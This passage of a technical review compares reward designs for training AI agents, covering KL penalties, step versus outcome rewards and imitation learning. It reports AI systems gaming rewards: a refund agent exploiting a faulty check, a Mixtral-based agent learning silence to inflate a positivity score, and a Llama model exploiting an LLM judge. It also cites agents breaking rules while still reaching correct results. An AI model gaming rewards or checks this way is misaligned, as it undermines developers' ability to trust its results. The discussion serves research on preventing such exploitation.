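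The remedy is a reward with an upper limit, or at least light tails. This has a drawback when large values are real. If a trading agent's reward stops rising above a certain profit, it gets no extra reward for very large gains, and a similar cut-off for losses would mean it gets no extra penalty for a disaster.

Pass-or-fail outcome rewards already have this protection. If the maximum reward is 1, a response that occurs 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to the average. An agent has to exploit a faulty check often to gain much from it, and doing so takes more nats of divergence from the trusted policy. But the refund hack in the worked example still reached 60% with rewards that never exceeded 1.

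### Unfamiliar situations

A penalty also relies on the reference policy behaving well. The developer may trust a group of people but have only a model that imitates them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the difference between the people and the model can make the penalty ineffective.

The argument starts from the imitator's uncertainty. In a situation unlike any in its training data, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that the people it imitates would never take, so it gives those actions some probability. The agent can exploit this by always taking such an action. If the imitator gives the action probability p, the agent then diverges from the imitator by log(1/p) nats, so a limit of 10 nats is loose enough to let the agent turn a one-in-22,026 chance into a certainty.

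In their formal proof, Cohen and colleagues consider a person who behaves normally until some unprecedented event and then pursues reward by any means. No past data can distinguish this person from an ordinary one, because the event has never happened. An ideal imitator must therefore give this possibility some weight, depending on how simple it is to describe. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and the proof shows that this happens extremely slowly.

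They looked for a milder version of the effect in a real model. Mixtral, a language model, played a student, and an agent based on Mixtral played the teacher. The agent was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded, and it could diverge from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. It learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Once the silence had begun, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing it added almost nothing to the divergence.

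When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85%. In longer conversations, the share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, even though the average divergence per token fell. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence over a conversation.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. In it, an agent incurs a one-time penalty to switch to a simple behaviour that the imitated people would probably never show. This does not establish that high-reward strategies are generally simple, or that such an agent would do anything catastrophic.

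As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives zero probability to paying a refund without an identity check, the agent can't take that action. These lowest probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a penalty based on the imitator is at least as strict as one based on the people themselves. Nobody knows how to compute this penalty efficiently for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues accept that it could prevent an agent from far exceeding human ability.

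### Small changes that add up

Over a long task, a policy can stay close to the reference at every step and still end up somewhere very different. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose reward overweights the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step. Its action probabilities barely change, but the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range.

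They propose penalising differences in occupancy measures, so that the comparison includes the blood sugar levels the policy leads to. They also replace the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which rises much faster for unusual behaviour. Making a one-in-100 action certain gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, and making a one-in-10,000 action certain gives 9.2. The corresponding χ² values are 99 and 9,999. Their objective uses the square root of χ², which still rises tenfold between these two cases, while the KL divergence only doubles.

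This choice comes with a guarantee. Let c be the correlation between the measured and true rewards under the reference policy. The true reward is certain to improve if

gain in measured reward > √((1 − c²) · χ²)

where the gain is in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, the measured reward has to rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations. The weaker the correlation, the larger the gain has to be. The χ² penalty also blocks the trick in the heavy-tailed example. Aiming for scores above a million makes the KL cost almost vanish, but the χ² value rises to about 100 million.

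Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on flawed rewards in several simulations, then measured the true reward. The table shows results from three of the simulations. Higher (less negative) numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
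| KL penalty on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented disaster in all three tasks. It also allowed a real improvement in traffic control, but in the glucose and pandemic tasks the policy ended up no better than the reference, or barely better. The χ² penalty on states and actions nearly matched training on the true reward in the glucose task but fell far short of it in the pandemic task. These results use the best penalty strength in each case, judged by true reward, which a real developer can't see. However, the χ² penalty worked well over a wider range of strengths.

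A penalty on differences in occupancy measure is harder to implement than one on differences in action distributions, because nobody can calculate the occupancy measure directly. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the difference with a discriminator, as GAIL does. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice to matter for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

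A KL penalty can also be small when an important part of a response changes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training in which a model earns reward for agreeing with the most common answer among its own attempts. Changing only the final answer incurs the penalty on fewer tokens than changing the reasoning, so the model can gain reward with the least penalty by settling on one answer and leaving the reasoning alone. The amount of a refund in an agent's log may also take up only a token or two, so changing it may add little to the penalty.

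### Which recipes keep the penalty

Since 2025, several training recipes for reasoning have dropped the penalty. The best known is *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It argues that training on human preferences should keep a model close to its starting point, but that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far away, which makes the restriction unnecessary. A fixed rule assigns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, so there is no learned reward model to exploit.

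Without a KL penalty, DAPO reached 50% on the 2024 AIME with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's version, and needed half as many training steps. This shows that a model can learn well without the penalty and counts against Korbak and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning without one leads to degeneration. It does not show that removing the penalty helped, because *DAPO* tests its other changes one at a time but never isolates this one. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long responses, follows DAPO in omitting the penalty.

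DAPO keeps a different restraint, clipping, which limits how much a single update can benefit from changing a token's probability. With the common limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise to about 1.2%. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28% to give unlikely tokens more room. Clipping compares the policy with a recent version of itself, so small changes can accumulate. At 20% per update, a token could go from 1% to 90% in about 25 updates.

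R1-Zero falls between keeping the penalty and dropping it, since DeepSeek regularly replaced the reference policy.

Training on human preferences usually keeps the penalty. The standard reason, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is that a policy may exploit errors in a learned reward model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* adds a reason that applies even when a program checks the answers. Without the penalty, the objective doesn't refer to the original model, so nothing in it discourages the model from losing abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

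It is less clear whether the penalty prevents exploitation in practice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a language-model judge. Under the default recipe, which had no KL penalty, the model learned to score well with that judge, but a stronger judge rated it poorly. Adding a penalty made little difference, and the model exploited the judge in similar ways at every weight from 0.001 to 0.1.

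This agrees with earlier work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a penalty produced higher measured reward for the same distance from the original model, but no more true reward than stopping early. In a chatbot experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the true reward from 9.2 to 16.8, slightly above the original model's 16.4. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but the unpenalised model had trained well past the point where exploitation began, so stopping early might have prevented much of the same damage.

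The weights are also hard to compare across experiments. The best policy depends only on the ratio of reward to weight, r/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A weight of 0.1 can restrain the policy strongly when rewards run from 0 to 1 but only weakly when a judge gives scores out of 100.

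## Which reward teaches more from the same data

When every attempt fails, an outcome reward gives GRPO nothing to reinforce, and staying close to a trusted policy doesn't help. A step reward can still rank the failures. Suppose one refund run verifies the customer and looks up the order before stopping, while another only verifies the customer. The first run gets a similarity ratio of 0.57 and the second gets 0.33, so training favours the run that got further.

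To provide that extra signal, someone has to write a template, demonstrate the task or label individual steps, while an outcome reward needs only a way to check the result. "The same data" can therefore mean the same tasks, the same number of attempts or the same amount of human work. Most experiments keep the tasks the same and let the other two vary.

### Early comparisons in mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. A model fine-tuned on full worked solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong. A model that saw only a few worked examples and then trained on an outcome reward got 23.5% wrong. When a separate reward model chose among several solutions from each, the error rates fell to 14.8% and 16.6%. The model trained on the outcome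 reward was nearly as accurate, with far less human-written material.

The results were different for the reasoning behind the answers. According to a technology news site's summary of the paper (He, 2022), process feedback cut the rate of reasoning mistakes from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% was the rate for the best earlier system, so the drop is not a direct comparison of the two rewards. Uesato and colleagues concluded that developers who need sound reasoning should use process feedback "or an approximation of it", and that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success.

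In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues revisited the question with a stronger model, many more human labels and the harder problems in MATH. OpenAI based its claim of a negative alignment tax on this work. For a controlled comparison, they trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions, with 1 to 200 solutions per problem. A large step judge replaced the human labellers. Some reward models learned from its verdict on each step, some from its single verdict on the whole solution, and some from a check of the final answer.

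Reward models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data. Those trained on a single verdict on each solution did better than those trained on an answer check, which accepts solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. All three methods used the same number of solutions, but step labelling could provide more labels, since a ten-step solution can have ten step labels and only one verdict.

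Lightman and colleagues used these judges to choose among finished solutions, not to train an agent. With the best judge, this method solved 78.2% of a representative sample of MATH test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the advantage of step labels over outcome labels at about 8%, and estimates that the same improvement would take roughly eight times as much computing power in initial training. Those figures measure how well a judge learns from labels. An agent might learn much less from the judge, as DeepSeek's disappointing experience with step judges suggests.

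### Supervised Reinforcement Learning

Deng and colleagues at Google and UCLA trained models on a step reward. Their method, Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL), rewards a model for how similar its action is to an expert's next action. They designed it for problems so hard that a small model almost never solves them.

The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,000 difficult questions, 60 of which were held out to choose the best version of each model. DeepSeek-R1 had written the solutions to these questions in numbered steps. A solution with N steps became N − 1 exercises in predicting the next step. The table shows the paper's average scores on four sets of mathematics problems.

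| Training | Average score | Used R1's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | No |
| Fine-tuning on R1's full reasoning | 16.6 | Yes |
| Outcome reward | 24.5 | No |
| Similarity to the whole solution | 25.9 | Yes |
| R³: outcome reward, starting partway through R1's solutions | 26.6 | Yes |
| Similarity to each step (SRL) | 27.6 | Yes |
| SRL, then outcome reward | 28.3 | Yes |

Fine-tuning made the model much worse. Deng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the model had to reproduce long, complicated reasoning token by token from few examples. DeepSeek successfully fine-tuned small models on 800,000 examples, so the result may not hold when demonstrations are plentiful. The outcome reward left the average almost unchanged. Training with it discarded questions on which every attempt had the same result, which probably left few to learn from because the questions were so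 hard.

SRL did better than R³, but by less than the table shows. The table lists SRL's average as 27.6, but its seven scores average 26.9, only 0.3 points ahead of R³. The other averages in the table are correct. SRL's listed average would be right if it had scored 55% on one test instead of the reported 50%, a difference of two questions.

Most of SRL's lead over the outcome reward also comes from single attempts at short tests. On three competition tests with 100 questions in total, SRL solved 29 and the outcome-trained model solved 25. When scores were averaged over 32 attempts at each question, which is a steadier measure, SRL was ahead on one test, by 13.2% to 11.1%, and slightly behind on the other two. On the fourth test, Minerva Math, SRL solved seven more of the 272 questions.

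R³ is the most informative comparison because it uses the same demonstrations as SRL but rewards outcomes. It starts the model near the end of R1's solution, where success is easy, then moves the starting point back. Its score suggests that much of SRL's advantage comes from having an expert's solutions, and less from rewarding the model for matching them closely.

SRL also depended on discarding exercises where all the model's attempts scored about the same. Without this filter, its average was 24.7, no better than the untrained model's. With the filter, breaking the solution into steps averaged 1.0 to 1.7 points higher than comparing whole solutions, depending on which SRL average is right.

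A 3-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. It averaged 16.4 before training, 17.7 with the outcome reward and 19.5 with SRL followed by the outcome reward. The combination may work because imitating an expert's steps produces the first successes, and the outcome reward then makes them more common.

Deng and colleagues also applied SRL to software agents. They cut 5,000 successful bug-fixing trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 exercises, each with Claude's command as the action to match. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems that each 7-billion-parameter model solved.

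| Model | Given the right files | Had to find the files |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| SWE-Gym-7B, fine-tuned | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| SRL | 14.8 | 8.6 |

This is a larger gain, on a task closer to what agents do. Deng and colleagues call the comparison with SWE-Gym-7B direct and fair because both models started from the same base. But another team trained SWE-Gym-7B on its own data, so the difference could come from the demonstrations as well as the method. The comparison also didn't include a model trained on an outcome reward. Deng and colleagues consider such training difficult here because checking a software fix is slow.

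### Matching the reference solution in arithmetic

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) of New York University ran a closer test of rewarding matched steps versus rewarding results. They trained a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO and identical settings for every reward. Their step reward, an adherence reward, was the share of steps whose calculation matched one in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

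| Weight on matching steps | Weight on the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

A ten-point lead on 1,319 test questions is too large to come from the choice of questions. It could still depend partly on chance in training, as the paper reports one result per reward and no measure of variation between runs. The dip at a weight of 0.1 is hard to explain without such chance, although Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflict. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the answer, so the step reward probably also gave some credit for correct results.

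Rewarding steps improved the model's answers but made its reasoning worse. In a sample of 45 questions, about 10 of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 18 for the outcome-rewarded model and 27 for the model with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The step-rewarded model's solutions were also further from the reference length, often because they repeated steps or digressed before returning to the problem. In their abstract, Palandye and colleagues describe its reasoning as more valid and closer to the reference length, but their table shows the opposite.

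On this sample, 64% of the step-rewarded model's steps matched the reference, compared with 77% for the outcome-rewarded model. Rewarding a model for matching the reference steps should make it match them more often, so either the sample is unrepresentative or the measurement differs from the one used in training.

Uesato and colleagues found that process feedback greatly reduced reasoning mistakes. Here, rewarding each matching calculation seems to have increased them while improving the answers. This reward gives no credit for connecting the calculations properly, which a competent step judge would check.

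### Recovering step rewards from totals

These experiments can't show whether outcome rewards contain too little information or current methods use that information inefficiently. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) addresses this question mathematically. It compares two versions of a fixed set of recorded trajectories, one with the reward for every step and the other with only the total for each trajectory.

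Their method looks for a rule that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums fit the recorded totals. It uses half the trajectories to find this rule and labels the steps of the other half with it. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then learn from the labelled half. The amount of data needed for an accurate rule grows roughly as

n ≈ H³ · C · log K / ε²

where n is the number of trajectories, H is the number of steps, K is the number of candidate rules, and ε is the acceptable error in the estimated value of a policy. One of the candidate rules has to be the true one. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the data by eight, which is expensive but far better than doubling the data with every added step.

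C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new policy would take that action in that situation to how often this happens in the recorded data. If the new policy always checks the refund rules at a certain point, and the check appears there in one recorded run in 20, C is at least 20.

Surprisingly, coverage of single steps is enough for learning from totals. Suppose a task has ten steps with two choices at each, and the recorded agent chose at random. Any one choice appears in about half the runs, so C is 2. A particular sequence of ten choices appears in about one run in 1,024, and researchers had expected learning from totals to depend on that larger number, 1,024.

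Jia and colleagues show that a rule that fits the totals can't do much damage by overrating one step and underrating another by the same amount. When many runs pass through the same situation, the data contains many combinations of earlier and later steps, because what happens next doesn't depend on how the agent got there. If the rule's error varied much between the earlier parts, it would cancel in some combinations but show up in others. A good fit to the totals therefore requires the error on each side of the situation to be nearly constant. Situations where this fails must be rare in the data, and the coverage ratio then limits how often the new policy can meet them.

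Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step labels probably comes from "algorithmic limitations". For instance, GRPO with an outcome reward does not assign credit to individual steps.

The theorem offers little help with a task that the agent never completes. If the data contains none of the actions that lead to success, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. If those actions are very rare, C is finite but the theorem requires an enormous amount of data. Step labels on the same trajectories leave the same gap in coverage, whereas an expert's demonstration adds actions that the agent did not find.

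Language models also lose much of the benefit. The argument relies on many routes leading to the same situation, but a language model's situation usually includes the whole conversation, so different routes lead to different situations. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole trajectories. An agent that kept only a short summary of its progress could avoid this problem if the summary contained everything that mattered.

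The theorem also covers only step rewards that add up to the outcome. A judge's opinion that a step is sound, or a match with a template, can carry information that the outcome does not contain, and the theorem doesn't compare an outcome reward with either.

### Where later theory finds a gap

Xie, one of the theorem's three authors, has since shown that learning from totals unavoidably takes more data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies the same kind of fixed dataset, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. With only totals, the number of trajectories needed grows as H⁴/ε², and no algorithm can do better apart from minor factors. With step rewards, the corresponding lower limit is H³/ε². The ratio between the two grows in proportion to the length of the task, so the difference matters more for an agent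 that takes 100 turns than for one that takes five.

The hard example is a simple chain with two actions at each step, no randomness in how the environment responds, and good coverage. The need for extra data therefore comes only from compressing many rewards into one number, not from exploration or an unpredictable environment.

The gap grows exponentially with the number of steps if a run counts as a success only when every step is right. Suppose a run has 20 steps, each with one right action out of two, and the recorded agent chose at random. About one run in a million succeeds, and the rest are marked as failures whether they contain one mistake or 20. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need at least 262,144 such runs to get its expected shortfall in success rate below one in eight. If every step were marked right or wrong, a handful of runs would show which actions were right.

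This is close to how many agent tasks work. In τ-bench, one wrong change to the database can fail an otherwise perfect run. This also fits the earlier theorem. An all-or-nothing result can be written as a sum if the description of each situation records whether anything has gone wrong yet. But the data would then contain hardly any late steps with a clean record, and C would grow exponentially.

A real agent can collect new data as it improves instead of learning from random runs. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) examines this case. Its algorithm deliberately tries policies that might be good. It needs only about H times as much data as a comparable method with step rewards, if some mixture of experience would cover every policy under consideration. But in general it has to solve an optimisation problem that is impractical for large models, and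 the common training methods don't explore this way.

Step rewards can also save a great deal of data in short tasks. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which the reward depends on d numerical features of the agent's choices. The data needed grows as d² if the agent gets a reward after each step, but exponentially in d if it gets only the total, because almost every choice gives the same total and the agent has to find the few better ones by chance.

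### Making step rewards out of results

If an agent can restart from the middle of a task, it can produce its own step rewards. It takes an action, tries the rest of the task many times from there, and records how often it succeeds. This method uses extra attempts instead of human labels.

The advantage of an action is its expected result minus the average expected result in the same situation. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding every step by its advantage leads to the best policy, whichever policy the developer used to measure the advantage. Using the expected result itself as the reward can lead to a worse policy.

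Suppose an agent chooses between two routes. Route X succeeds 60% of the time whatever the agent does next. Route Y succeeds if the agent makes the right second move and fails otherwise, but the policy used to measure expected results makes that move only 10% of the time. If the reward for each step is the expected result after it, X gives 0.6 twice, for a total of 1.2, and Y gives 0.1 then 1.0 with the right move, for a total of 1.1, so the agent learns to take X. Now suppose the reward is the advantage, which is the change in expected result from each step. If the measuring policy chooses X and Y equally often, the advantages total 0.25 on X and 0.65 on Y, so the agent correctly learns to take Y.

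ReasonRAG (2025) uses rewards of this general kind to train a model that answers questions by searching documents. It explores many continuations of each partial answer and favours steps that lead to a correct answer by a short route. With about 5,000 training questions, it did better across five benchmarks than Search-R1, which learned from about 90,000 questions with an outcome reward. Although ReasonRAG used fewer questions, exploring many continuations for each one takes a lot of computation. The two systems also used different training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

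In robotics, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, get step rewards without restarting tasks. They train a discriminator, as GAIL does, but it learns to tell the robot's own successful attempts from its failures. The reward at each step is

r = outcome + λ · log(w⁺ / w⁻)

where w⁺ is how common that situation and action are in successful attempts, w⁻ is how common they are in failures, and λ sets the weight of the step reward. A move that is three times as common in successes earns 1.1λ, and one that is equally common in both earns nothing. A cap on the logarithm stops rare moves from dominating.

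Tsao and colleagues tested the method on π₀, a robot-control model with 3.3 billion parameters. They chose four simulated tasks on which it already succeeded 10–30% of the time. With the step reward, it reached 90% success in roughly half as many steps as with the outcome reward alone. On a real robot arm, the method raised success above 80% on three tasks, measured over 20 attempts at a time. The outcome reward alone produced no improvement on two of them, picking up an object and opening a drawer.

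This is better evidence on data efficiency than the mathematics results, because both versions received the same pass-or-fail information. The step reward used no human judgement or template, so the gain came from using the results more fully, as Jia and colleagues' diagnosis would predict. Penalising moves typical of failures also helped. In one test, the robot learned more slowly as the researchers mixed more successful attempts into the examples of failure.

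When the robot started from scratch with 200 successful demonstrations, GAIL did equally well, although it received no outcome reward. Tsao and colleagues think success was easy to recognise from the demonstrations because the tasks were simple.

Tsao and colleagues also prove that the best policy under the new reward is still best under the outcome reward if the environment always responds the same way to the same action. Customers are less predictable, so a lucky success could make a poor move look promising. The researchers suggest using the method for language models but have not tested it on them. The method can speed up learning when successes are rare, but only after the first one, because it needs at least one success to compare with the failures.

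### An experiment that would settle it

None of these comparisons uses the same tasks, attempts and human help for every reward. A decisive experiment could use a simulated service desk with a reliable check of the final database. Researchers would train four copies of one agent, each on a different reward: the outcome, a template match, similarity to an expert's steps, or a step judge's ratings. They would repeat each run several times. A fifth copy would get the outcome reward but start partway through the expert's trajectories, as in R³. This copy is needed to separate the value of the demonstrations from the value of rewarding resemblance to them.

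The researchers would plot success against the number of attempts, and then against the hours people spent on templates, demonstrations and labels. A template that covers thousands of refunds might do well on the second plot even if a step judge did better on the first. They should also continue training until the scores stop rising, since a reward that teaches quickly might still lead to a lower final score.

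The tasks should vary in length and in how often the untrained agent succeeds. If step rewards help mainly by producing the first successes, their advantage over result rewards should shrink on tasks the agent can already sometimes do. If they help mainly with credit assignment, the advantage should persist on those tasks and grow with the number of steps.

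## Which reward holds up on longer and unfamiliar tasks

An agent can learn quickly from a reward and still be unprepared for a longer task, a new tool or a changed rule. An agent trained to follow a sequence may not know how to continue once it leaves that sequence, while one trained on results may have learned a shortcut that works only under its training conditions.

### How small errors compound

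Suppose an agent learns to handle refunds from recordings of an expert. The expert never opens the wrong order, so no recording shows what to do after that mistake. If the agent opens the wrong order, it is in a situation it has never practised and is more likely to make another mistake. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that because of this effect, the upper bound on an imitating agent's extra errors grows with the square of the task's length.

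Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J(π) is the agent's total cost over a task of T steps, J(π*) is the expert's, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is how often the agent's action differs from the expert's in situations the expert would meet. The chance of an error somewhere in the task is at most Tε, and an error can add up to T to the total cost, so the extra cost is at most T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the limit as the smaller of T and T²ε, since T steps that cost at most 1 each can't add more than T.

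Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of erring at each step and never recovers, so every step after its first error is also bad. It averages about 0.055 bad steps over 10 steps and about 4.9 over 100, which is 89 times as many on a task 10 times as long. An agent that recovered immediately after each error would average 0.01 bad steps over 10 steps and 0.1 over 100.

Some problems reach quadratic growth, so no better guarantee holds in general. Mistakes do less harm in many real tasks, because an agent that opens the wrong order can usually just open the right one.

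In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' remedy, the agent acts and the expert then says what to do in the situations the agent reached. The developer adds those answers to the training data, retrains the agent and repeats the process. The extra cost grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows linearly with T. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

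### Learning to recover

The quadratic bound applies to supervised fine-tuning, where the agent practises only in the expert's situations. An adherence reward may have the same weakness, depending on which situations the agent trains in. Deng and colleagues' SRL starts every exercise from the expert's history, so the agent never has to continue from its own mistakes. Matching a whole run against a template, by contrast, scores the agent's own attempts, including those that go wrong.

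Practice off the expected path helps only if the reward favours getting back to a good result. Suppose an agent refunds the wrong amount, notices, reverses the payment and refunds the right amount. It logs A, B, C, D, reversal, D, E. Against the template ABCDE, exact match gives this run 0 and the similarity ratio gives it 2 × 5 / 12 = 0.83. If the template lists only event names, an agent that leaves the mistake alone logs ABCDE and gets full marks under both rules. Both rules therefore teach the agent not to correct the refund. An outcome reward gives full marks to the corrected run and nothing to the uncorrected one.

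Outcome rewards have a different weakness, which is that they give the agent no reason to keep a step that never changes the result in training. If every customer in training is owed a refund, the agent may learn to skip the policy check, then pay everyone when customers with expired refunds arrive. A template that included the check would have preserved it. Cao and colleagues' corrupt successes show that agents can break rules and still get the right result, and a shortcut like this would build on that behaviour. However, the main experiments with changed rules do not isolate a learned shortcut, so this objection rests mostly on argument.

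### Changing the rules after training

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model under one rule and tested it under another. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

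Chu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model so that it produced usable output. They then trained it further with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal computing power for each. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and the percentage of correct navigation moves under the new rule.

| Task | Starting model | Further fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
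|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Further fine-tuning made the model worse every time, while reinforcement learning improved it. Chu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on trajectories that contained errors and feedback, but performance under the new card rule still fell. They concluded that fine-tuning itself, not the data, causes memorisation.

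Only the card game in the paper used an outcome reward, although the paper is often read as support for outcome rewards in general. In the navigation task, the model gained a point for each correct action and lost a point for each wrong one, and the evaluation counted an action as correct if it matched the expert's. This is close to an adherence reward, and it produced the larger gains. The results are therefore evidence against imitation by fine-tuning, but not against using adherence as a reward.

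The navigation scores also don't show how route length affects success. If 45% of moves are correct and errors are independent, an agent completes a ten-move route about three times in 10,000. In the image version, neither method completed more than 1% of routes under the new rule.

Reinforcement learning failed when Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, because the model's answers were too disorganised to score. It also couldn't fix a model that had already overfitted to the old rule.

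The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits training on the model's own attempts for the resistance to memorisation. If that is right, an adherence reward should also provide this resistance whenever the agent generates the attempts it is trained on.

### Fine-tuning on better data

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and traced much of it to training prompts that never changed. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A Qwen model fine-tuned on the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" solved 98% of familiar puzzles but none when the prompt gave the moves new names.

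To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a test in which the prompt gave new names but the program accepted only the old ones. The model solved 93% of these puzzles. It had kept its skill at Sokoban but learned to ignore a part of the prompt that never changed in training.

Giving the moves random names in every training example raised success with unseen names to between 84% and 92%. When the demonstrations also included written reasoning, success rose to between 97% and 100%, and the model solved 40% of the hardest puzzles, up from 19%.

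Lin and colleagues report that this recipe matches or beats reinforcement learning, but their Sokoban reward was also an adherence reward, giving 1 for the expert's move and 0.1 for a different move in the right format. The reinforcement-learning model was also briefly fine-tuned on written reasoning first, so the fairest comparison is with a model fine-tuned on the same kind of reasoning without random names. The table shows the Qwen results as percentages.

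| Sokoban test | Fine-tuned on reasoning | Rewarded for the expert's move |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100 | 90 |
| Moves renamed as letters | 73 | 76 |
| Moves renamed as numbers | 80 | 69 |
| Moves renamed as mixed symbols | 22 | 55 |
| Larger grid | 53 | 34 |
| Two boxes | 57 | 36 |
| Larger grid and two boxes | 28 | 10 |

Agents trained with the adherence reward handled new names about as well as those trained by imitation, but they did worse on harder puzzles. One possible reason is that a position often has several good moves, while agents were rewarded only for the one a search program had chosen.

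When Lin and colleagues dealt five cards instead of four in the card game, which used an outcome reward, the reinforcement-learning model's success fell from 93% to 22%. The model fine-tuned on reasoning fell almost as far, from 95% to 26%, so the drop isn't evidence of a shortcut. With a Llama model, reinforcement learning did best on five cards, at 37% compared with 23% for the best fine-tuned version.

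Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons also gave fine-tuning too little data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. But reinforcement learning used eight attempts per question, while the usual fine-tuning set had one correct solution per question.

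Fine-tuning performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning when Hou and colleagues matched the number of correct attempts, about 39,000. It performed equally well when they added about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers, which may still contain useful steps. The best mixture, with 90% of its data from the reinforcement-learning model and 10% from a larger model, outperformed reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they include more of the rare solution methods.

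Some of these differences probably come from how the models formatted their answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the untrained model scored 9.2% and the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. A model fine-tuned on one solution per question from the larger model scored 1.1%. That is far below chance, so this model had probably stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could read.

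Both rebuttals show that fine-tuning can generalise, but both relied on reinforcement learning to produce training data. Lin and colleagues took their written reasoning from a model they had first trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and most of Hou and colleagues' best data came from a similar source. Good demonstrations can pass on what a model has learned from rewards.

### Three rewards for chains of tool calls

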